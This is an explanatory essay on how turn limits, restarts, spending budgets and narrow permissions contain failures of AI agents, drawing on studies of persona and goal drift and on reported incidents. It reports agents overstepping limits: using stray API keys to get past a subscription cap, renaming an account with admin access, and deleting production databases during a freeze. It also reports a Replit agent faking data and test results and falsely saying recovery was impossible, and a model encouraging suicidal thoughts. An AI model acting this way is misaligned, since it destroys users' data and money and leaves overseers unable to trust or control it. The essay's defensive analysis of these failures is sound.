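A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to speak as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of how far a model has moved from that character. They had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. The Assistant Axis is the direction given by the difference between the average activations for these roles and those for the ordinary assistant. The researchers could then track a model's position along this axis during a conversation.

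Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. How far the three models moved from the assistant's range depended far more on the subject than on the length of the conversation. They stayed within it when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

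Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the model's position from the user's latest message. The message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. If so, the length of a conversation doesn't itself cause drift, and a request for a checklist might immediately return the model to its usual position. A turn limit would then help only because people tend to confide more, or press harder, as a conversation continues. However, the effect of the latest message is hard to separate from that of the earlier conversation, since what a user writes depends on everything that came before.

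A model can also leave its character too quickly for any practical limit on turns to prevent it. In a two-turn test, the researchers assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question and then asked it something harmful. The further the model was from the assistant's position after the first turn, the more likely it was to answer harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

Lu and colleagues propose adjusting the model's activations directly. Whenever the model's position on the axis falls below a chosen minimum, the software raises it to that minimum. With the best settings, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The method lets the conversation continue, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. For such a company, a turn limit may be one of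 the few tools available.

In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. It had opened the chatbot to testers on 7 February, and within days some of them published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In a session of about two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers in a tone the company hadn't intended. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day, and told them to clear the conversation between sessions. It raised the session limit to six turns a few days later and to thirty by June.

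The limit may well have helped, but nobody can tell how much from these events. Microsoft imposed it on everyone at once, leaving no comparable group with longer sessions, and was also changing the chatbot during the same weeks. The users with the strangest conversations had also been asking about the chatbot's rules and feelings, questions much like those that moved Lu's models out of character. A five-turn limit leaves less room to build up to such questions, so it could have worked even if length alone did no harm.

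### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They compared three open-weight models with GPT-4.1, their standard for staying on goal. In one experiment, the models played customers with specific goals, such as changing a flight. At each turn, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how differently each model and GPT-4.1 would continue the conversation. The divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Over the eight to ten turns of a conversation, it rose and fell within a band rather than continuing to rise.

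To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and on average it stops changing at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this level was 20.4. Restating the user's goal at turns four and seven lowered it to 17.6, although in some cases the drift resumed afterwards.

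The negative slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise in the measurements would also produce one. A lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even when nothing is pulling the model back. Ten turns is also very short compared with an agent's run of several hundred steps. And drift that has stopped growing can still be too large, as when a model settles into ignoring half its instructions.

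If drift levels off within a few turns, a cap has to be very low to prevent it. Cutting a run from 500 steps to 50 would leave nearly all of the drift. A reminder every few turns would probably reduce drift more, and it wouldn't interrupt the work.

Vending-Bench, a test published by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in 2025, offers evidence from much longer runs. An agent manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs that exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues recount that every model had some runs that derailed through misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run derailed and when the context window filled up, which suggests that the models weren't simply running out of memory.

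A cap just below the size of the context window would therefore protect well against compaction loss but poorly against this sort of breakdown, which could come well before that point or long after it.

### What a fresh start is worth

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) offers one of the cleaner comparisons between starting a new conversation and continuing an old one. The study took 600 tasks, such as writing a function or a database query, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions accounts for little of the drop.

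For two of the models, the researchers also tried repeating the information, on four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces together in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

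The first and third rows show the effect of a fresh start. In both, the latest message gives the model all the information, and the main difference is whether the old conversation comes before it. The old conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 18. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer before they have all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their earlier answers. A reminder supplies the missing details but leaves those answers in the conversation.

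*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the diagnosis, attributing the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that a method aimed at this gap substantially reduced the loss across a range of models. The practical advice is similar either way, since a new conversation with a complete request leaves less room for misunderstanding.

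A turn limit isn't a good way to get this benefit. In a smaller test with the same two models, the loss appeared as soon as the information was spread over two turns, and spreading it further made little difference. Starting again helps once the user knows everything the task requires, which could be after two turns or twenty. An agent that receives a complete brief at the start avoids this problem, although it may meet a version of it whenever it discovers a new requirement partway through.

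The evidence from long agent runs is less encouraging. During the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a software bug kept crashing the agents' sessions. Each time, the harness cleared the session and pointed the agent back to its project files with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet both runs ended with similar failures. Two runs on different research questions aren't enough to measure the effect of a reset, but the extra resets evidently didn't stop the drift. This may be because the agent read its own files after every reset, including any bad decisions it had written down.

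A limit on running time may not prevent drift if the agent leaves notes for the next run, because notes can carry drift over just as they can carry a mistaken belief. If the notes misstate the goal, the new agent has no earlier conversation to check them against and may treat the mistake as its instruction.

An agent that has drifted is also unreliable at reporting its original goal. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was pursuing. In the hardest version of the experiment, the models that had drifted most in their trading also misstated their goal most often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs. It would probably have put the wrong goal in a handover note written at that point. The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues makes it more plausible that such an error would carry over to the next model, although the model taking over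 in that experiment received a complete record rather than notes. A short note gives the next model fewer bad examples to copy than a complete record does, but it may also state the wrong goal more plainly.

Even deleting the notes doesn't undo the work already done. In one version of the experiment, the goal changed partway through. After long takeovers, most of the models that Menon and colleagues tested put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent with no history would receive the same portfolio and have to notice the problem for itself.

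An operator who relies on restarts should therefore keep the original instruction somewhere the agent can't edit and give it word for word to every new run. The operator can then limit the agent's notes to facts about the work, such as which invoices it has already paid. Those facts may also be wrong, but the operator can check them against the accounts.

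## Do budgets stop runaway spending?

Every paid request has a price, so spending is much easier to measure than how far an agent has drifted or whether its steps are correct. A budget limits the harm itself, while a timer limits running time, which only tends to rise with the harm. A budget that counts all the spending therefore gives a firmer guarantee than any other cap on an accidental failure.

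### How a loop becomes expensive

A runaway loop usually begins when a step fails. The model keeps retrying the step with small changes, as the invoice agent did, and if it keeps generating new variations, only a limit will end the run.

Each retry also tends to cost more than the last, because the model rereads the whole history each time, old errors included, and providers charge for what it reads. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, the number of tokens the model reads over n steps is:

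total input = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens, each step adds 1,000, and input costs $4 per million tokens. A run of 100 steps then costs $23.80 in input, and a run of 200 steps costs $87.60.

Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which is called caching. With a 90% discount, the 200 steps would cost about $9.50. The cost would still grow roughly with the square of the run's length, because most of the money would still go on rereading. The context window eventually limits this growth. No single step can cost more than reading a full window and writing the longest permitted reply, so a very long run costs roughly in proportion to its length.

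Agents that start other agents multiply runaway spending. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from Forcepoint, a data security company, that one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of further operations. Forcepoint sells protection against such problems, but its claim is plausible, because if an agent gives ten child agents the same broken tool, the operator pays for ten loops.

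### The most that a group of agents can spend

An operator can work out the worst case before starting anything:

maximum cost = calls allowed per agent × maximum cost per call × number of agents

Suppose each agent can make up to 75 calls to the model, which matches AWS's default step limit. Each call can read up to 100,000 tokens and write up to 4,000, and input costs $4 per million tokens while output costs $20. A call then costs at most 40 cents for input and 8 cents for output, so 75 calls cost at most $36. Twenty agents that each have their own cap can spend up to $720.

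Every factor needs a real limit. If the model has a million-token context window and the operator sets no lower input limit, a call can cost $4.08 and an agent $306. The number of agents is probably the easiest factor to overlook. If the first agent can start twenty others, and each of those can start twenty more, there could be 421 agents and a bill of $15,156, even though no agent spends more than its $36.

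A single budget for the whole group avoids this problem, because the limit no longer depends on the number of agents. The group can exceed the budget only by the cost of calls already under way when the money runs out. Twenty such calls at 48 cents each would add $9.60. The harness can prevent this overrun by setting aside the maximum price of each call before sending it.

A budget works the same way whatever causes the agent to loop. The operator doesn't need to know whether the hazard rises or falls during a run, or whether the model has misunderstood its goal. Ordinary software can reliably catch an overspend by adding each new charge to the total and comparing the result with the limit. Catching a compounding error is harder because it requires a good judge of the work.

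But the formula covers only calls to the model, and agents can buy other things. An agent can rent a cloud server with one cheap request, but the operator then pays for the server by the hour and keeps paying after the agent stops. A budget has to include such purchases, and something has to shut the servers down when the budget runs out.

### Loops that ran up real bills

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes an accounting agent caught in a very fast loop. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to paid services) in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), drawing on the same report, explains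 that a financial company had set the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the database should have recorded that there was no data. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem.

The average call cost about $3.33, so a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at its average speed. If early calls cost less than later ones, as they would with a growing history, the agent would have made more than 150 calls before stopping. Either way, the budget would have limited spending to $500, plus the cost of any calls still under way.

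If one run in a thousand goes wrong in this way, the budget reduces the company's expected loss per run from $50 to 50 cents.

At $3.33 each, these calls were unusually expensive. That would pay for more than 800,000 input tokens at the price in the example above, so the agent may have been sending enormous prompts or paying for something other than a language model. It made about four calls a second, which suggests many were running at once. If fifty calls had been under way when a $500 budget ran out, the final bill could have been about $670, still a small fraction of $50,000.

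Churchill argues that the company needed a hard limit that the software checks before each paid call. A spending dashboard or an alert would have come too late, since somebody has to read it and act. Churchill also recommends limiting the rate of calls. At ten calls a minute, the agent would have made 600 calls in an hour and spent about $2,000. The rate limit would have given somebody time to notice the loop, but wouldn't have stopped it.

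A slower case began in May 2026 on DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts how an agent asked to join so that it could index the network. The agent told the administrators that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in their repositories. Its operator was far less careful about money and let it rent servers without approval or a spending limit. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes how the agent rented five large AWS servers, each with 48 processors, for a job that one server at $5 to $10 a month could have done.

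Most of the bill came from retries. When the deployment hit errors, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created more servers and load balancers, which spread traffic between servers. After about 24 hours, the bill had reached $6,531.30. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

This case is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, points out that it rests on statements by the agent's operator and an account by Lan Tian, a member of the network, which outsiders can't easily check. Cross also mistakes Lan Tian for the operator. Some members deliberately tried to waste the agent's resources, for instance with tarpits, which feed automated visitors endless useless text, so the incident wasn't purely an accident. Their efforts don't explain the oversized servers or the repeated deployments, but they may have kept the agent busy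 for longer.

The operator had set a time limit of sorts. The agent said its deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire. At $6,531 a day, a week would have cost more than $45,000, and servers already running would normally continue after the key expired.

Billing alerts wouldn't have helped much either. According to Wiggers in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, cloud billing data runs roughly a day behind spending. The whole incident lasted about a day, so a limit that relies on this data could take effect only after most of the money had been spent.

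Small users have the same problem. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes coming home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than twenty times. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, and the agent had gone into a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a computer at home that he wasn't checking. His account bought more credit whenever it ran low, and he had never limited how often. The loop cost him just under $500.

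The table shows what two limits would have done in these three cases, assuming each agent spent at a steady rate. For Albergotti's agent, it uses $100 a day. For the DN42 agent, it assumes that reaching the limit also shuts down the servers.

| Case | Actual bill | With a one-hour limit | With a $500 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | about $50,000 | $500 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | about $270 | $500 |
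| Albergotti's agent | just under $500 | about $4 | just under $500 |

The one-hour limit is almost perfect for Albergotti's agent but useless for the accounting agent, which spent money thousands of times faster. The $500 budget caps every bill at the same amount, but it would never have stopped Albergotti's agent, because $500 was too much to spend on that job.

### Loops and limits outside the model

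The software around a model can also run out of control. A user of OpenAI's community forum reports in *GPT-5.6* that Codex made 25,000 calls on 29 July, used up the user's whole allowance and produced nothing. The user had run larger jobs earlier that month without trouble. The logs recorded 76 restarts in one session, and the user suspects the program was stuck restarting and compacting its history.

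A step limit might have done little here if the fault also reset the step counter. If a 75-step limit had started again at each of the 76 restarts, the program could still have made 5,700 calls. An allowance set on the account doesn't reset when the program restarts. If that allowance is fixed, the user can lose one period's allowance but can't be billed for more.

A subscription allowance limits spending only if the agent has no other way to pay. In another forum post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes splitting a large image and video job across ten Codex sessions. One session reached the subscription's limit, found an API key in a file in its working folder, and wrote scripts that used the key to send the work to OpenAI's API, which charges for each request. In one day, the account made 1,917 requests and was charged about $453. The user's July bill was $812.47,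 although they had set a limit of $600.

This agent was probably just trying to finish its job, not to evade the limit. One source of computing had run out, and the folder held a key to another. But the result was the same as deliberate evasion, because the agent's spending moved outside the subscription that the budget covered. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have prevented this, so a budget may need a scope cap to work.

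### Large bills that aren't runaway loops

Some of the biggest reported AI bills come from ordinary use. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that an unnamed company spent roughly that amount on Claude after failing to limit its employees' use. The report describes many people using a product heavily, with no agent stuck in a loop, though people often mention the case alongside runaway agents.

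The $500 million figure is hard to judge because outsiders can't check it while the company is unnamed. For comparison, Tom's Hardware reports that the three-person team of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 Codex agents and used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's models in 30 days. OpenAI paid the bill, which came to about $13,000 per agent. At that rate, $500 million would pay for about 38,000 agents working all month, which a very large company could conceivably run.

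Steinberger's agents made 7.6 million requests, hundreds of times as many as the accounting agent. They reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes, as his team wanted. The number of requests or dollars spent is therefore not enough to distinguish a loop from heavy use. Their average request cost only about 17 cents, compared with $3.33 for the accounting agent, but the cost of a request doesn't establish whether it was useful.

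Heavy use also calls for a different kind of budget. A limit of $36 per run doesn't stop an employee from starting a thousand useful runs. Forcepoint recommends budgets for each API key, user and team, which would at least show a company where its money is going. Management has to decide whether the work is worth the price, and a budget can only prompt someone to raise the question before the bill arrives.

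Stolen API keys can produce the same sudden bills as a loop. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' keys and resell access to the models. In one case, they made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges for the victim. Wiggers mentions a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 for a single day after attackers obtained its keys.

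A budget inside the agent's harness wouldn't have stopped these thieves, because someone with the key can call the model without going through the harness. A hard limit on the key or the account would have, because it applies no matter who is spending. At the average spending rate in the first case, a $500 limit would have taken effect in about 15 seconds. Alerts are easier to avoid. One group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

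### Harm that a budget doesn't count

The accounting agent could write to the company's live billing databases, and its loop disrupted real transactions as well as wasting money. A $500 budget would have cut its calls by about 99% and probably prevented much of the disruption, but the agent could still have written something damaging on its first call. Churchill would let such an agent only propose corrections and have a person or a second check apply them. This would have protected the transactions even without a budget, but the company would still have paid for the useless calls.

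Some very harmful actions cost almost nothing. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single request. A budget small enough to block that request would also have blocked nearly everything else the agent did.

Such failures seem to be more common than runaway bills, at least among publicly known incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which agents damaged a real system, lost money or acted without permission. According to its chart, 10 involved financial harm, which includes bad trades as well as runaway bills, and 69 involved deleted data or code. Its text gives 19 and 65. The exact shares don't mean much, given this discrepancy and the fact that Cyera sells data security. Companies may also find it easier to keep an embarrassing bill quiet than a missing database. Even with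 these caveats, it would be wrong to assume that a tight budget makes an agent safe.

A budget also doesn't prevent waste below the limit. Suppose a company runs 100 agents a day, each with a $36 cap, and each wastes $30. The company loses $3,000 a day, or $90,000 over 30 days, without any agent reaching its cap. A shared daily budget would limit the total, but the company would have to know what a normal day costs to set it well.

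The harness can catch some of this waste much earlier by checking for signs that an agent is stuck. It might end a run after five identical requests fail in a row, perhaps at a cost of a few cents. That rule works well for an agent that keeps submitting the same server template, but it would miss the invoice agent, which changed its request slightly each time. To catch that agent, the harness would have to count failures of the same tool or check whether the results table was still empty. Somebody has to guess in advance what being stuck looks like, so these rules work best alongside a budget that limits spending when the guess is wrong.

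## Do narrow permissions contain accidental escalation?

The agent whose request deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds was trying to fix a login problem. Accidental escalation usually follows this pattern, in which an agent responds to a minor problem and does far more damage than the problem would have.

Accidental escalation takes at least three forms. An agent that meets an obstacle may widen its task or its access, perhaps by changing a setting nobody asked it to change. It may attempt a repair that destroys something valuable. And when several automated systems respond to one another, each can overreact to the one before until a small change becomes a large one.

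Narrow permissions contain the first two forms of accidental escalation well, as long as the agent can't find broader permissions elsewhere. They help less with the third, where the agent takes a kind of action its job requires, but on too large a scale.

### Widening the task

Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat. Instead of searching the directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

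The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Since the agent spent the last 81 turns waiting, both changes must have come within roughly the first 17 actions. A limit of 20 steps would have cut nearly 80 steps of waiting, and AWS's default of 75 would have cut 23. Neither would have prevented the renaming, and a one-hour time limit would never have taken effect.

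Stopping the agent or returning it to an earlier state doesn't restore the account's old name, because the name is stored in the chat system. Restarting the agent can add to the damage. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored from a checkpoint repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by labelling each request so the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second version may not match the first.

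An ordinary employee's login would have prevented the renaming. The task required sending a chat message, which doesn't require administrator access. With that login, the agent could still have sent its question to the wrong person and waited for an answer, but a time limit would have shortened the wait.

It's harder to guess what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have searched the directory, which would have solved the problem, or tried another workaround. But an ordinary login would have limited it to fairly harmless workarounds.

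### Repairs that destroy something

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Citing Lemkin's posts, Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent also produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that the database could not be restored, which delayed the recovery.

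A time limit would have helped only if it had happened to expire before the agent ran the destructive commands. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, but a permission limit could have enforced it by giving the agent's login read-only access to the live database until the freeze ended.

Giving the agent its own copy of the database is better still, because it can then keep working. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from live ones. With this separation, the same commands would have deleted a test copy.

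Access to Replit's documentation on backups would have helped the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent couldn't read it, so it couldn't direct Lemkin to the right way to restore his data. He eventually recovered the data by hand. Operators who limit the changes an agent can make have no reason to stop it from reading about recovery.

The second case is harder, because the user had asked for a deletion. In November 2025, a developer was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to work on an unfinished app. Windows Central explains that the app's server needed a restart, and that this meant clearing its cache, a store of temporary files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command that the agent ran:

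`rmdir /s /q d:\`

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` also removes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The agent had targeted the whole D: drive rather than a folder within the project. The user said attempts to recover the files largely failed. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent was in Turbo mode, so no person checked the command first.

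A rule against deleting anything would have made this job impossible. The operator has to limit where the agent can delete, for example by running it under a user account that can write only to the project's folder. The mistaken command would then have failed everywhere else on the drive. It could still have deleted the whole project, but a developer who keeps a copy elsewhere can recover from that.

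Both accounts come from the people who lost their data. Google confirmed only that it knew of the drive report and was investigating. The agents' explanations add little, since a model asked why it did something can produce a plausible answer that doesn't reflect the actual cause. These gaps in the evidence don't much affect the argument about permissions, because an agent can't delete a database with a login that doesn't allow it, whatever led it to try.

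### Why a timer is too slow

The nine-second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. When its login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the hosting company's system deleted the backups too.

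A time cap prevents a deletion only if it ends the run before the agent makes the request. Even a five-second cap might not have stopped this one, because the harness might have let the call finish, and the hosting company may carry out a request after the agent has stopped. A ten-minute cap allows 67 deletions of that length, one after another.

The agent hadn't been given permission to delete the database. *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), a release from the security company Secure.com, reports that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Somebody had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it permitted any operation, including deletion. The agent therefore widened its access before attempting a destructive repair. The first step resembles what the Codex session did when it reached its subscription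 limit and found a key in its working folder.

Stray keys matter more once an operator has narrowed an agent's permissions, because the agent is then refused more often and has more chances to look for a workaround. Suppose an agent with wide permissions meets an obstacle in one run out of ten, and an agent with narrow permissions in one run out of two. Suppose also that either agent responds to 1% of obstacles by destroying something, which costs $10,000 with wide permissions and $100 with narrow ones.

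| Arrangement | Obstacles per run | Cost of a destructive response | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide permissions | 0.1 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Narrow permissions | 0.5 | $100 | $0.50 |
| Narrow permissions, with an all-purpose key in reach | 0.5 | $10,000 | $50 |

Narrow permissions cut the loss by 95% if they are complete, but if the agent can find and use an all-purpose key, the expected loss is five times what it was with wide permissions. Nobody seems to have measured how often refusals lead agents to search for keys, so the real ratio could be much smaller. Still, an operator who tightens an agent's permissions should search its folders for keys at the same time.

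Separate backups limit the damage when permissions fail. The loss from a deletion is roughly the data created since the last backup that the agent couldn't reach. Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS at first had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. A daily copy under a different login would have cut the loss from about ninety days of records to one. Railway, the hosting company, later restored the missing data from its own off-site backups and introduced a delay before deletions take effect. Such a delay helps a lot because it gives a person time to cancel a deletion that would otherwise take nine seconds.

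### Choosing what to forbid

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) puts much of the blame on logins that grant more access than the job requires, such as a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's whole workspace. With such a login, a small reasoning error can have very large effects. Errico also doubts that people can review each action as it happens, since agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and tired reviewers start approving everything.

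Errico proposes that software check every action before it runs. The software would always block some actions, such as deleting a production database. It would judge others by their context, so an agent could delete records if the user had asked it to "clean up my test data". If the context was unclear, the action would wait until it was clarified. The proposal is a specification for others to build and includes no test results.

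A list of forbidden actions protects only against what its writer thought of. Deleting a production database is an obvious entry, but few people would think to forbid an agent from renaming its own chat account. A rule can also be worded too narrowly. One of Errico's examples of a forbidden command is `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a Unix computer. A filter that looked only for that text would have let the Antigravity command through, because Windows has a different command for the same operation.

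Permissions avoid both problems by allowing only what the task needs. The chat agent needed to read the directory and send messages, so its login could have allowed only those two things. If an account can't write to a folder, the folder stays intact whatever command the agent uses.

But basing permissions on the task works only if somebody knows in advance what the task needs. That is easy to know for asking a colleague a question, but hard for repairing an unfamiliar server. For open-ended work, Errico's checks on context could be more useful. A check could have detected that the user asked to clear a cache but the command named a whole drive. Doing this reliably would take good judgment, though, and the check would probably rely on another language model that makes mistakes of its own.

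### Agents that amplify one another

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies the third form with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how much to make. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Only the retailer sees what customers want, the players can't talk to one another, and shipments typically take two weeks.

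These conditions tend to magnify changes in demand. Suppose customers usually buy four cases a week and then start buying eight. The retailer's stock falls, so it orders twelve cases, eight to meet the new demand and four to catch up. If each player likewise orders the amount requested from it plus the increase it has just seen, the wholesaler orders 20, the distributor orders 36 and the factory makes 68. The factory's output has risen by 64 cases in response to a four-case rise in customer demand. This is called the bullwhip effect, and people playing the game produce it too.

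A limit on order size interrupts the process. If no player in this example can order more than 16 cases, the retailer still orders 12, and everyone above it orders 16. The limit on the wholesaler also protects the distributor and the factory, because they never receive the inflated order.

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of a language model, each making its own decisions. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each main model, keeping customer demand and the prompts the same. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, which was 33% lower than that of student teams. But its costs varied widely between runs, and the worst run cost 8,644.

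The researchers call this instability the agent bullwhip. In any given week, the retailer's orders differed only slightly from one run to the next, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal. The researchers measure this by dividing the variance of one player's orders across runs by the variance of orders from the player it supplies. If that ratio is 2 at each of three links, the variance is eight times as large at the top of the chain as at the bottom.

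The differences between runs also grew from week to week, because an early order changes the stock and backlog that affect every later order. A shorter game would therefore have looked more stable. In a real supply chain, restarting the agents midway would help less, because the surplus beer would still be in the warehouse.

Changing demand didn't cause all of the instability. When customers bought exactly four cases every week, orders still became more variable further up the chain. Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and using the most common one didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and repeatedly make the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or forgetting beer that is already on its way.

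The cap gave each agent a fixed budget, and the software refused any order that exceeded the remaining funds. This reduced the total cost of the chain by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick 17B. For Llama, the variation between runs (the standard deviation as a share of the average cost) fell from 46% to 37%. The paper also gives Llama's starting figure as 52%, so the improvement could be larger.

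This simple rule saved a lot, but giving agents more information sometimes cut costs about as much. When Long and colleagues told every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by about 18% for GPT-5 mini, 38% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for Llama. Providing five weeks of demand history, with an analysis of how much demand varied, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, far more than the budget did. The stronger models did worse with that extra history than with the current figure alone.

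Training affected cost more than the budget did. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B, a small model, on simulated games, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs than other attempts in the same situation. The budget figures for average cost and worst run in this table are calculated from the percentage reductions the researchers report.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst of 30 runs |
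|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With a budget | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| After training, no budget | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The budget made Qwen's results about as consistent as training did, and removed most of the excess in the worst run. But training reduced the average cost by 40%, compared with 22% for the budget. (Elsewhere the paper gives the budget's saving for this model as only 3%, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Adding a budget to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

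Training isn't always an option. It worked when all four players learned together from their combined experience, but when each player's model was trained separately on only that player's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies may not want to share their costs, and a company that rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it. A budget doesn't require shared data or access to the model.

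Long and colleagues set the experiment's budget at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. In the standard game, customers want four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week for the remaining 21, a total of 184. If a case costs one unit of money, each agent could order 368 cases over the game. A real company would have to guess the total demand, and could set the budget so low that its agents couldn't respond to a real rise in demand.

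With a fixed total, an agent could also spend its whole budget on one very bad order in week six and have nothing left for the rest of the game. A limit on each order would prevent that but could allow steady over-ordering, so a company might want both limits.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with one product and four players in a line. Real supply chains have contracts, several suppliers and people who question a strange order. The experiment is good evidence that capping the size of actions can dampen a chain reaction among language models, but weaker evidence of how much money a company would save.

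### Limits on automated trading

Financial regulators have required caps of this kind for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for US brokers in November 2010, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker must set credit and capital limits in advance and have controls that keep orders within them. Under the text in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, the controls should reject an order that would exceed a limit, so the check happens before the trade, when it can still prevent the loss.

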